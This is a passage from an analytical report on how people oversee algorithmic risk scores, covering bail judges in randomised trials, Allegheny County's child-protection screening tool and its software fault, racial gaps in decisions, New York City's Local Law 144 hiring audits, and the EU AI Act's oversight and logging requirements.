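Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, propose grading decisions by what would happen under each option, including the harm of locking up someone who would have behaved. They applied this method to a randomised trial of 9,855 cases in Utah, where judges saw a widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in a random half of cases. The judges were much harsher than the PSA's recommendations. In 52.7% of cases decided without the score, they required cash bail although the PSA would have recommended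 release without cash bail. This fell to 46.1% when they saw the score.

Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much harm one thinks cash bail does. The case for showing judges the score is stronger if demanding money from people who may not have it is very harmful, and weaker if cash bail does society little harm and prevents some crime. An auditor who reports only a misconduct rate has already taken a position on this, perhaps without noticing.

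### Race

Among defendants equally likely to misbehave, about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release than the algorithm did, though they did not eliminate the gap. More accurate judges also tended to have smaller gaps, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for the sake of racial equality.

The study found that judges became less likely to release other defendants after handling the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over a judge's next four shifts, release rates fell by 5.4 percentage points. The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white ones. These defendants had nothing to do with the crime, and misconduct among those released barely changed. The overreaction came from the weaker group of judges, with no clear change in the better group. An auditor could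 look for the same pattern elsewhere, for example among loan underwriters in the weeks after a large default.

Judges can also widen racial gaps by following a score unevenly. According to the research review in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, after Kentucky introduced bail recommendations based on risk scores, judges overrode them in favour of harsher terms more often for Black defendants than for comparable white ones. Albright (2023) found that recommending leniency increased the gap between Black and white defendants with the same scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others.

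A court can show a racial gap in lenient bail even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose every defendant is recommended for lenient bail. One judge follows 90% of the recommendations and hears 80 white and 20 Black defendants, while another follows 50% and hears 20 white and 80 Black defendants. Then 82% of white defendants get lenient bail, compared with 58% of Black defendants. An auditor who examined each judge separately would find no gap, so auditors also need to check the whole court.

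Albright argues that judges follow lenient recommendations because they can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a violent crime. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient bail 50% more common. A later version of Albright's paper lowers this estimate to 30–40%, and its abstract no longer mentions the racial result, so that result deserves some caution. Staff who screened child-protection calls in Pennsylvania had the opposite effect, narrowing a racial gap.

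### A trial in which the score did not help

The results of a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were less favourable to risk scores. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. Judges chose between cash bail and release on a signature, and saw the PSA's recommendation in a random half of cases. They disagreed with the recommendation in about 25% of cases when they saw it, compared with 30% when they did not. But seeing it did not significantly change how often they were wrong.

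A trial that randomly decides whether judges see the risk score can compare decisions made with and without it, without extrapolating. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants. Judges who see the score release 620 people who then behave, and judges who don't see it release 600 such people. Because defendants were assigned at random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. Judges who saw the score must therefore have required bail from about 20 fewer of them. This difference can be estimated without knowing how many of the people required to post bail would have behaved.

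Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the PSA would have done by itself. No case in the trial was decided that way, so they could only calculate a range of possible results. The range still clearly showed that using the PSA alone would have meant cash bail for more people who would have behaved.

This result doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that 90% of judges did worse than a score, because the two studies compare different things. In the Wisconsin cases that judges decided without seeing the PSA, it recommended cash bail in about 36%, while the judges required cash bail in only 25%. Most defendants behave, so a harsher rule will usually make more mistakes if wrongly requiring bail counts the same as wrongly releasing someone. Angelova and colleagues removed that difference by comparing judges with an algorithm that released the same share of people. A score can therefore rank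 defendants well by risk and still produce bad recommendations if its cut-off is in the wrong place. The Wisconsin judges may also have been better, or the PSA may have been a worse score, but neither study can settle that.

An auditor should test the ranking and the cut-off separately. If the ranking is good but the cut-off is bad, moving the cut-off is easier than replacing the judges or the score.

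### Using the method on lenders, recruiters and moderators

Angelova and colleagues think their method would work wherever cases are assigned to decision-makers almost at random and the decision-makers have a known goal, provided the auditor can measure whether that goal was met for the people selected. They suggest lending, hiring and medical testing. An organisation would also need to record the model's score, the decision and the decision-maker's name for every case. Each decision-maker would need a large caseload, and the study left out judges with fewer than 100 cases.

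Lending is the most promising of these. Repayment is a clear outcome, and underwriters will have comparable caseloads if each loan application goes to the next free underwriter. The comparison fails if difficult files go to senior staff or if applicants choose their own branch. Interest rates can also distort it, since an underwriter who charges a higher rate may cause some of the defaults. The method will provide little information about applicants whom every underwriter refuses. It would work best for applicants with fairly good scores, because most of them get loans from most underwriters.

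Hiring is harder to audit this way than the researchers suggest. When a manager hires five of 100 applicants, the auditor learns almost nothing about how the other 95 would have performed, and extrapolating from a 5% hiring rate to 100% would be guesswork. The managers in the study of hiring exceptions also worked at different locations, each with its own applicants. The method might suit an early stage of recruitment where most high-scoring applicants go on to a standard test. The auditor could then estimate how the applicants a recruiter rejected would have done on the test, though not in the job.

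Content moderation often meets the first condition, because reviewers take posts from a shared queue. But no later event, like a default or a missed court date, proves that a post broke the rules. The method is also much less necessary for moderation, because a removed post still exists and someone else can read it, whereas nobody can go back and release a defendant to see what happens. Blind re-review is therefore simpler and better. Random assignment is still useful for finding unusually strict reviewers, as long as the auditor compares people working from the same queue. At Meta, for example, reviewers of ordinary users' posts shouldn't be compared with the teams that handle listed users.

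Auditors should not use the method where decision-makers legitimately have several goals. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* recounts that when Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing, judges were lenient with young defendants despite their high scores. An auditor who counted only new crimes would mark that leniency as a mistake, but a judge may reasonably think that a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence.

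College admissions have the same difficulty, so that paper addresses the narrower question of whether the choice of model affects who is admitted. The researchers built two equally accurate models that put more than 70% of applicants in different score bands, then randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw for each of 19,545 applications. Getting the more favourable score did not meaningfully improve an applicant's chances. The choice of model therefore had little influence on whom the officers admitted, though the experiment does not show whether they chose the right students.

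## Child-protection staff who caught a faulty risk score

Most of the bail judges did worse than a risk score when they overrode it. The best-known evidence in favour of discretion comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a software fault gave staff the wrong scores for some families. Their decisions still matched the correct scores, which they never saw, better than the wrong ones they were shown.

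### From a phone call to a decision

When a teacher or relative reports a concern about a child, a call screener writes up the allegation and searches the county's records on the family, which can include earlier reports, criminal cases and public mental health care. The county must investigate some allegations, such as sexual abuse. For the rest, staff decide whether to "screen in" the report, which means someone visits the family, or "screen out" the report.

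Since August 2016, screeners in Allegheny County have also run a predictive model, which the county describes in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Before it had the model, the county found that staff were screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigating 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

The first version combined two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again within two years if staff screened the report out. The other predicted whether the child would go into foster care within two years if staff investigated. Each model gave each child a score from 1 to 20, but staff saw only the highest score for the family.

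A foster-care score of 18 or more made a report a "mandatory screen-in", though a supervisor could still drop it after documenting a reason. Supervisors also made the final decision on other reports and could freely disagree with the score.

It is unclear whether screeners formed their own view before seeing the score. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners making a recommendation and then running the tool. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes screeners using the score to make the recommendation. An auditor would need to know which account is right, because a score can't influence a recommendation the screener has already made.

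### What the wrong scores revealed

The fault made some database searches return zero when the family did have records. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen up to December 2017. Most of the scores staff had seen were correct or nearly so. The researchers excluded cases in which staff had no choice, which left 11,802 reports.

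They first checked whether staff used the tool at all. The share of reports that staff investigated stayed at around 45% after the launch, but for families who met the mandatory threshold it rose from 58% to 71%. The researchers then looked at cases where the score was wrong:

| What staff saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Other scores of 11–15 | About 30% |
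| Mandatory label, all cases | 66% |
| Mandatory label shown by mistake | 57% |

The 66% includes the mistaken labels, so the difference between correct and mistaken labels was more than nine percentage points. Families who should have had the label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score staff saw, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Outside the top range, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct scores. A later analysis, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), also found "a slight tendency of automation bias" where dropping a case needed a supervisor's approval. The approval rule may have discouraged some correct overrides.

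The investigators' findings support the screeners' decisions. Among investigated families with scores of 11–15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score should have been higher, compared with 15% of the others. The county did not share scores with investigators, so their findings were a fairly independent check. But the check has the usual selective-labels problem, because nobody visited the families whom staff had screened out.

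### Did anyone notice the fault?

The results show that staff didn't blindly follow the score, but not that they recognised when it was wrong. Suppose 100 families should score 19 but are shown as 13, and another 100 are correctly shown as 13. A screener who relied only on the displayed score would investigate both groups equally often. A screener who read only the records would investigate more of the first group, because their records are more worrying. That screener would seem to be correcting the score without having seen it.

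The change in decisions after the launch suggests that staff paid some attention to the score. But if the mandatory label caused the rise from 58% to 71%, staff should have investigated fewer of the families whose label was missing because of the fault, and they did not. Perhaps running the tool led screeners to read the records more carefully, or perhaps there were too few badly wrong scores to detect a difference.

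A search that wrongly returns zero also affects only families who have something on record, so the families with wrong scores weren't a random sample and may have differed from the rest in other ways. Some scores changed for other reasons, such as staff later identifying another person as the perpetrator, so the "correct" score occasionally included information that staff didn't have at first. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought these changes mattered less.

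Even if staff handled individual cases well, the county could have found the fault sooner with a better decision log. Staff had to document their reasons for dropping a mandatory case, but not for investigating a family with a low score. Ten notes in a week reading "long history, low score" would have given engineers good reason to check the database.

### The racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Their first estimates of the racial gap were 9 percentage points under staff and 20 under the score alone. The county then supplied better data, and the team published new figures in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*:

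| Who decided | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff narrowed the gap only compared with a policy the county never adopted. The gap in their decisions was barely different from what it had been before they had the tool. The study is therefore good evidence against automating these decisions, but only weak evidence that staff using the tool were fairer than staff alone.

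The hypothetical policy would also have led to more investigations overall, covering about 59% of Black and white children combined, compared with 47% under staff. The higher rate may exaggerate the difference in gaps but probably doesn't explain it. Investigating only the children with mandatory labels would have led to far fewer investigations than under staff, and the gap would still have been 11.7 points.

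Staff often disagreed with the score. In the original data, their decisions differed from the hypothetical policy for about 35% of Black children and 37% of white children. The rates were similar, but the direction of the overrides varied by race. Of all Black children, staff screened out 22.3% whom the policy would have selected for investigation and investigated 13.1% whom it would have screened out. For white children, the figures were 17.6% and, going by the paper's totals, about 19.5%.

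Staff narrowed the gap, but their decisions at first seemed less accurate than the score alone. The original paper counted an investigation as correct if the child went into foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and counted screening out as correct if neither happened. By that measure, the score was right for 51.0% of children and staff for 46.5%. With the corrected data, staff were right for 50.4% and the score for 48.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell which was more accurate.

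The measure is doubtful because the decision can affect the outcome. An investigation can lead to a foster placement that would not otherwise have happened, and that placement then makes the investigation look correct.

A smaller racial gap also isn't proof of better decisions. If the Black children in these reports were in more danger on average, investigating both groups at similar rates would leave some of those children unprotected. If people report Black families too readily, a higher score may partly reflect those reports, and staff would be right to discount it. The study could not separate these possibilities. Accuracy differed by race by 5.8 points under staff, compared with 13.6 under the score alone, though this depends on the same doubtful measure.

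### What staff said they were doing

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in July 2021. Staff complained that the tool did not properly account for the allegation. In one case, the family of a child who was already in custody scored 20, but the screener wanted to drop the report because there was no point in investigating. In another, the tool labeled a family low-risk, but the screener wanted to investigate because the mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine.

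Nine of the 13 thought the tool scored families with more public records too high. A parent's visits to a private therapist, for example, may not appear in the county's data. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who thought a prison sentence from ten years earlier was irrelevant to a current report. Since Black families have more such records on average, discounting those records would narrow the racial gap even if nobody was thinking about race. Five screeners said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported, but one supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome".

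Staff gave these explanations at least three years after the decisions. The researchers had also shown them figures on the racial gap before asking for their thoughts, so some may have come up with a reason to fit the result.

Recording discussions as they happen avoids relying on what staff remember. Wildeman and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado, which uses a tool by the same designers. Caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. Like the Allegheny staff, they criticised the tool for relying too much on history and lacking context. But Wildeman and colleagues describe these criticisms as rationalising disagreement with the score. A reason recorded at the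 time can still be an excuse, so an auditor should check it against the case file.

### Why oversight may have worked here

De-Arteaga and colleagues thought a key factor was that staff could still search the original records, which were correct even when the tool had read them as zero. If the screen had listed the facts behind each score, staff might have spotted the fault, or they might have trusted the list and stopped checking the records.

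The researchers thought it particularly important that the staff had also learned to make these decisions without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the score more closely than senior workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced. New staff may simply use the tool better. But if having worked without the tool is what helps staff catch its mistakes, fewer mistakes will be caught as the senior workers leave.

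Having more time probably helped the staff too. Kawakami and colleagues watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half, about six minutes each, using a report a screener had already prepared. The people who copied a biased AI in the University of Washington's hiring experiment had less than a minute per résumé. Allegheny's staff could also discuss hard cases with colleagues. They had the authority to disagree, although one screener complained of "very limited power" over the final decision.

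Nobody has tested these conditions separately, so it is uncertain which mattered. Other workplaces may get different results even if their staff have similar freedom. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. The judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences.

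*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, found that giving workers access to an algorithm's risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### A test that didn't need a fault

The Allegheny fault was an accident, and deliberately showing staff wrong scores for real children would be unethical. Auditors could instead plant fictitious test cases, or choose at random between two models when neither is known to be worse, as in the college admissions experiment.

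*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* reports that the models disagreed about 14,305 applicants, by an average of about two points on a ten-point scale. Officers saw a single score, with no indication of how uncertain it was. Those applicants had about a 4.4% chance of admission if officers saw the higher score and 4.0% if they saw the lower one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the true effect could be as large as 1.1 percentage points, which would raise a 4% chance of admission by more than a quarter.

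As in Allegheny, good judgment is hard to distinguish from indifference to the score. Applicants with higher scores were admitted more often, and the researchers argue from this that the scores mattered to officers. But the models had learned from the university's past decisions, so this would happen even if nobody looked at the scores.

### The Allegheny tool today

The county was still using the tool as of October 2026 and says it supports professional judgment rather than replacing it. But the fault and the racial comparison both concern the first version, which the county replaced in November 2018. The second version stopped using public-assistance data and dropped the model that predicted new reports. It also added a low-risk label that makes screening out the default, so a supervisor now has to override the tool before staff can investigate some low-scoring families. Staff handled this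 kind of decision best during the fault.

The tool has also faced complaints of disability discrimination. According to ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, a lawyer complained to the US Justice Department on behalf of the Hackneys, a couple with developmental disabilities whose baby daughter had gone into foster care. The lawyer filed or assisted with similar complaints for two other Allegheny families. The Associated Press described the department's response as a civil rights investigation, but ABA Journal reports only that the department considered a formal investigation. No outcome seems to be public. The studies of overrides compared families by race and neighbourhood poverty but not by disability, so they cannot show whether staff corrected the tool's scores for parents like the Hackneys.

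## What New York City's hiring law and the EU AI Act ask of the human step

Allegheny County decided for itself which decisions its staff had to explain in writing, and few laws would have made it do more. Two laws that deal directly with software and human judgment don't require anyone to test how well the people using the software decide. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have some hiring software tested for bias every year, but only if the software plays a big enough part in their decisions, so a strong human role can exempt an employer from the audit. The European Union's AI Act instead requires organisations that use high-risk AI to put capable people in charge of it.

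### When a New York employer needs an audit

The New York City Council passed Local Law 144 in 2021. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144*, covers software whose score, classification or recommendation employers use to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". That wording could include most hiring software, since a recruiter who reads a score before choosing has arguably had substantial help.

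The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) narrowed them before it began enforcing the law in July 2023. Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if an employer does at least one of the following:

- relies solely on the software's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in another way, including by a person.

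The rule therefore covers an employer that lets software overrule its recruiters, but not one whose recruiters overrule the software.

An employer can need an audit even when a person makes the final choice. DCWP gives the example of software that screens résumés early in hiring. But the test of weight depends on how an employer describes its process. Suppose one firm counts the software's score for 40% of each candidate's total, the interview for 35% and the résumé for 25%. It needs an audit. A second firm using the same software does not need one if it counts the score for 30%, the interview for 40% and the résumé for 30%.

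The software may still decide most of the ranking at the second firm. If its recruiters give nearly everyone 7 or 8 out of 10 for both the interview and the résumé, those marks can separate two candidates by at most 0.7 points in the total, while software scores that range from 1 to 10 can separate them by up to 2.7. Many recruiters don't use a formula at all, so the "weight" of the score is whatever the employer believes it to be.

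Within weeks, the law firm Gibson Dunn (2023) observed that the definition appeared to let employers skip the audit when they used a tool outside the listed circumstances. In ION Analytics' *NYC AI Audit Law*, an adviser reports that several clients put their audits aside after the rule came out because they thought they had enough human involvement.

Some of them were probably right about the law. But the law requires an employer to examine less if it says that people make its decisions. The employer doesn't have to publish any evidence for that claim, such as how often its recruiters depart from the software's ranking, and it doesn't have to audit the recruiters.

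### What the audit calculates

If software selects candidates or sorts them into classes, an independent auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two, then the impact ratios. If the software gives scores, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor must not have helped build the tool and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

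Ratios for combinations of sex and race can reveal gaps that the separate ratios don't show. In DCWP's invented example of résumé software, women have an impact ratio of 0.979 and no racial group falls below 0.84, but the ratio for Native American women is 0.789. But that figure comes from only 17 women, and selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless numbers, but it also means small groups may never appear in the results.

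The scoring rate has a more serious weakness, because few employers interview everyone who scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 candidates and 16 of them are men, men are four times as likely as women to get an interview, and the ratio in the published audit will still be 1.00.

Another problem is that the auditor leaves applicants who do not state their sex or race out of the calculation, although it must report how many there are. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found that tools which appear to pass the four-fifths benchmark could often fail it once these people are considered. In DCWP's own example, the résumé software also assessed 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 100 of them were Black and the software selected 30 of those, the ratio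 for Black applicants would fall from 0.84 to 0.79, just below the benchmark, assuming that the rate for white applicants did not change.

The auditor never has to compare the software's output with what recruiters did next, which is the biggest omission for anyone interested in human judgment. When the software scores candidates, the audit covers only the scores. An employer whose recruiters interview 40 of the 50 high-scoring men and 20 of the 50 high-scoring women can therefore publish the same clean result as one whose recruiters treat both groups alike.

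It is less clear whether audits of selection software cover human decisions. DCWP illustrates a selection rate with 100 Hispanic women, of whom 40 are "selected for an interview after use of" a tool. Those 40 selections could include choices that recruiters made after seeing the tool's output. If so, the ratio would at least capture the combined effect of software and people, but readers of the audit could not tell how much of a gap came from each.

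Employers must also tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. Candidates may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. Even a candidate who gets a human review knows nothing about the reviewer's record, because no law requires employers to disclose bias among human reviewers (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024).

### Few audits and little enforcement

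In the autumn of 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits. The students searched as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. After checking the results and writing to employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

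These numbers cannot show whether employers are disobeying the law on a large scale. An employer without an audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its use, or might be breaking the law. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

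The published audits are also probably skewed toward good results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought many tools on the market would fail that benchmark, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a poor result may keep using the software. But publishing the result could help someone sue under other discrimination laws, and a lawsuit may cost more than the city's fines of up to $1,500 a day for each violation.

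More audits appeared later. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In September 2024, Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the city had brought no enforcement actions.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP relied on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline, operators misdirected 75% of them. DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential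 problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office.

Answering complaint calls properly will be of limited help, because applicants rarely know whether software ranked them or how much a recruiter relied on the ranking. Better reviews of published audits will not find employers that wrongly decided they didn't need an audit. DCWP's most useful promise may therefore be to interview employers and watch demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. An inspector who watches a recruiter work through 50 applications will learn more about how much weight the recruiter gives a score than one who reads the employer's policy.

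The New York City Council has since ordered a study of how these tools affect employees (*Local Law No. 25*, 2026). Employees see how managers use the software, so their evidence could help establish which employers the hiring law should cover.

### Overseers under the AI Act

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose. Software for filtering job applications or evaluating candidates is high-risk, as is most software that assesses people's creditworthiness. A European employer therefore cannot avoid the Act simply by giving its recruiters more say in the decision. The Act exempts some listed systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, as a tool that scores individual applicants normally would.

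The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for hiring and lending from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices do not apply until 2028.

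The Act divides responsibility for oversight between a system's provider, which supplies it, and its deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

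These are duties to make good oversight possible. A bank could arguably meet them with a well-trained underwriter who has full authority to override the model but never does, or with one who uses that authority mostly against a particular group, though discrimination law would still apply.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. A provider could include overrides among the recorded events, but the Act does not list them.

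The EU AI Act is more specific about logs for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that identifies people at a distance. These logs must include when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Two people must normally verify each match separately before anyone acts on it, but the Act does not require the logs to include the reasons for their conclusions.

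For a hiring or lending system, the provisions on oversight and logs come to this:

| | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the log | Events relevant to risk and monitoring | Whether to record the person's decision and reasons |
| The overseer's ability | Competence, training, authority and support | How often the overseer is right |
| Overrides | The ability to disregard or reverse an output | How often people do so, and to whom |
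| Time for review | No minimum | How many cases an overseer handles in a day |
| Keeping the log | At least six months | Whether it lasts until the outcome is known |

A log can miss the human decision for a mundane reason. A model might recommend refusing a loan at 10:02, and an underwriter might approve it in the bank's older software at 10:09. The model's log could end at 10:02 and still be a complete record of what the model did. Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest goes further by requiring the company to document every underwriter's decision.

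Six months is also a short time for testing human judgment. An employer that deletes its logs after six months can't compare a recruiter's choices with whether the people hired were still in the job after a year. Financial regulations may require banks to keep records for longer, but a staffing agency may not have to.

In *Better Together?* (2025), a legal article unrelated to the child-protection experiment of the same title, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi of KU Leuven in Belgium find other weaknesses in the Act. The provider has to identify the oversight measures before it knows much about the workplace where people will use the system, and the Act does not require it to work them out with the deployer. An employer might want its recruiters to judge each candidate before seeing the score, but it can't easily arrange that if the provider's software always shows the score first.

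The provider may not know enough about its own product, either, because many recruitment systems now contain a general-purpose language model from another company. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with an Italian bank to turn the Act's requirements into practical questions for developers. They warn that missing technical information about the language model can make it hard for the deployer to oversee the system meaningfully. In the process they describe, human resources staff still make the final decision, but they could have the authority to reject a ranking without being able to find out what it was based on.

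### When a score counts as the decision

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people rights when no human is meaningfully involved. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them in some circumstances, including with explicit consent, but the person affected can then usually ask for human intervention and contest the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a German credit agency had supplied a score to a lender, which then refused the applicant a loan. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, so a credit agency's legal duties can depend on how bank employees use its scores.

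New York's rule also depends on how heavily people rely on software, but heavy reliance there triggers an audit of the software, whereas in the EU it gives the applicant rights. In both places, the organisation that uses the score is best placed to know how much its staff rely on it, and may have an interest in understating that reliance.

Regulators have tried to stop organisations from adding a person just for show. European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office advised in 2020 that Article 22 still applies to a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped". According to Green, both warned that if people agree with an algorithm too often, their decisions may count as solely automated. To show otherwise, an organisation needs a log of when its staff agreed with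 the output and when they overrode it. The British advice is now dated, since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's rules on automated decisions, but organisations still need this evidence.

An override rate is useful evidence but a bad target. If software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override only those 20, or 2%. If a manager worried about appearances told staff to override 10%, at least 80 of those 100 overrides would be mistakes. When the rate is low, someone should check a sample of cases, including some where the software was wrong, to see whether the reviewer noticed.

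### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that better drafting alone would not fix these policies. Of the 41 policies in his survey, 20 restrict only "solely" automated decisions, so an agency can avoid the restrictions by having someone approve every output. Another 14 emphasise human discretion, although most of the evidence he reviews suggests that people override algorithms badly. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Training and explanations don't reliably improve oversight, and explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice.

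A policy that promises protection people cannot provide may do harm by making a poor algorithm seem safe. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with known concerns about errors and bias, though discretion does not make the score more accurate. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no purpose unless it changes some sentences, and that it must then be good enough to justify changing them.

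Oversight can also move blame from the people who chose a system to the people who operate it. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the technology and the city's police chief blamed the investigators. The investigators had done poor work, but they had not chosen to buy the system, which the chief himself had admitted was wrong 96% of the time. An audit of only the investigators' decisions would have missed the more important decision to buy the system.

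Green wants to put the burden of proof on government agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The agency would test the arrangement in experiments, perhaps first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would keep monitoring the algorithm once it was in use, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

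The cases in earlier sections give Green considerable support. Most of the bail judges did worse than the score, and many résumé screeners copied a biased AI. But Allegheny's staff made decisions that matched the correct scores despite seeing wrong ones, a result Green acknowledges, and suppliers on Credit2B reduced late payments when they had more discretion. These mixed results weaken the claim that oversight generally fails. They are also a stronger reason to make each agency produce its own evidence, because success in one office does little to predict success in another.

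A practical difficulty with his proposal is that experiments may not predict how staff behave at work, as the opposite results from the European Commission's recruiters and the University of Washington's résumé screeners suggest. A more basic difficulty is that it requires evidence for algorithms and for combinations of algorithms and people, but not for people deciding alone. If the evidence is lacking, the agency goes back to human judgment, which may be worse. A court whose judges detain the wrong defendants could reject a helpful score for lack of proof and never have to test the judges. It would be more consistent to require evidence for whichever method the agency wants to use, including its current one.

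### Oversight as fairness and accountability

Corrêa and colleagues accept much of this criticism but defend oversight for three reasons. A person may catch discrimination that the system would otherwise cause. A person or organisation can be held responsible for a decision, which a machine cannot. A person may also respond to someone's circumstances with empathy. They give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a learning disability, undiagnosed mental health problems or trouble at home, and arranges support instead of just recording the poor marks.

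Green's evidence counts most against the first of these. The argument from accountability may still hold, since somebody may need to answer for a decision even if they are no better than the machine at making it. But it holds only if the right person answers. Corrêa and colleagues themselves call the appointed overseers the weakest link, and worry that the Act puts too much of the burden on them. They think the deployer should define and test the overseers' tasks before assigning them, and should answer for how it did so. Recording who made each decision would also help. OpenAI's critics and executives still disagree about who decided not to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge user, although several people had reviewed the account.

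The case for empathy is strongest when it leads someone to find out more, as when the teacher gains private information. A lender who feels sorry for one applicant and not another has learned nothing, and may be kinder to people who remind them of themselves. An auditor can partly tell these cases apart by asking what new fact the person deciding found, and whether they looked equally hard for such facts in other people's cases.

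### What the EU's data protection supervisor recommends

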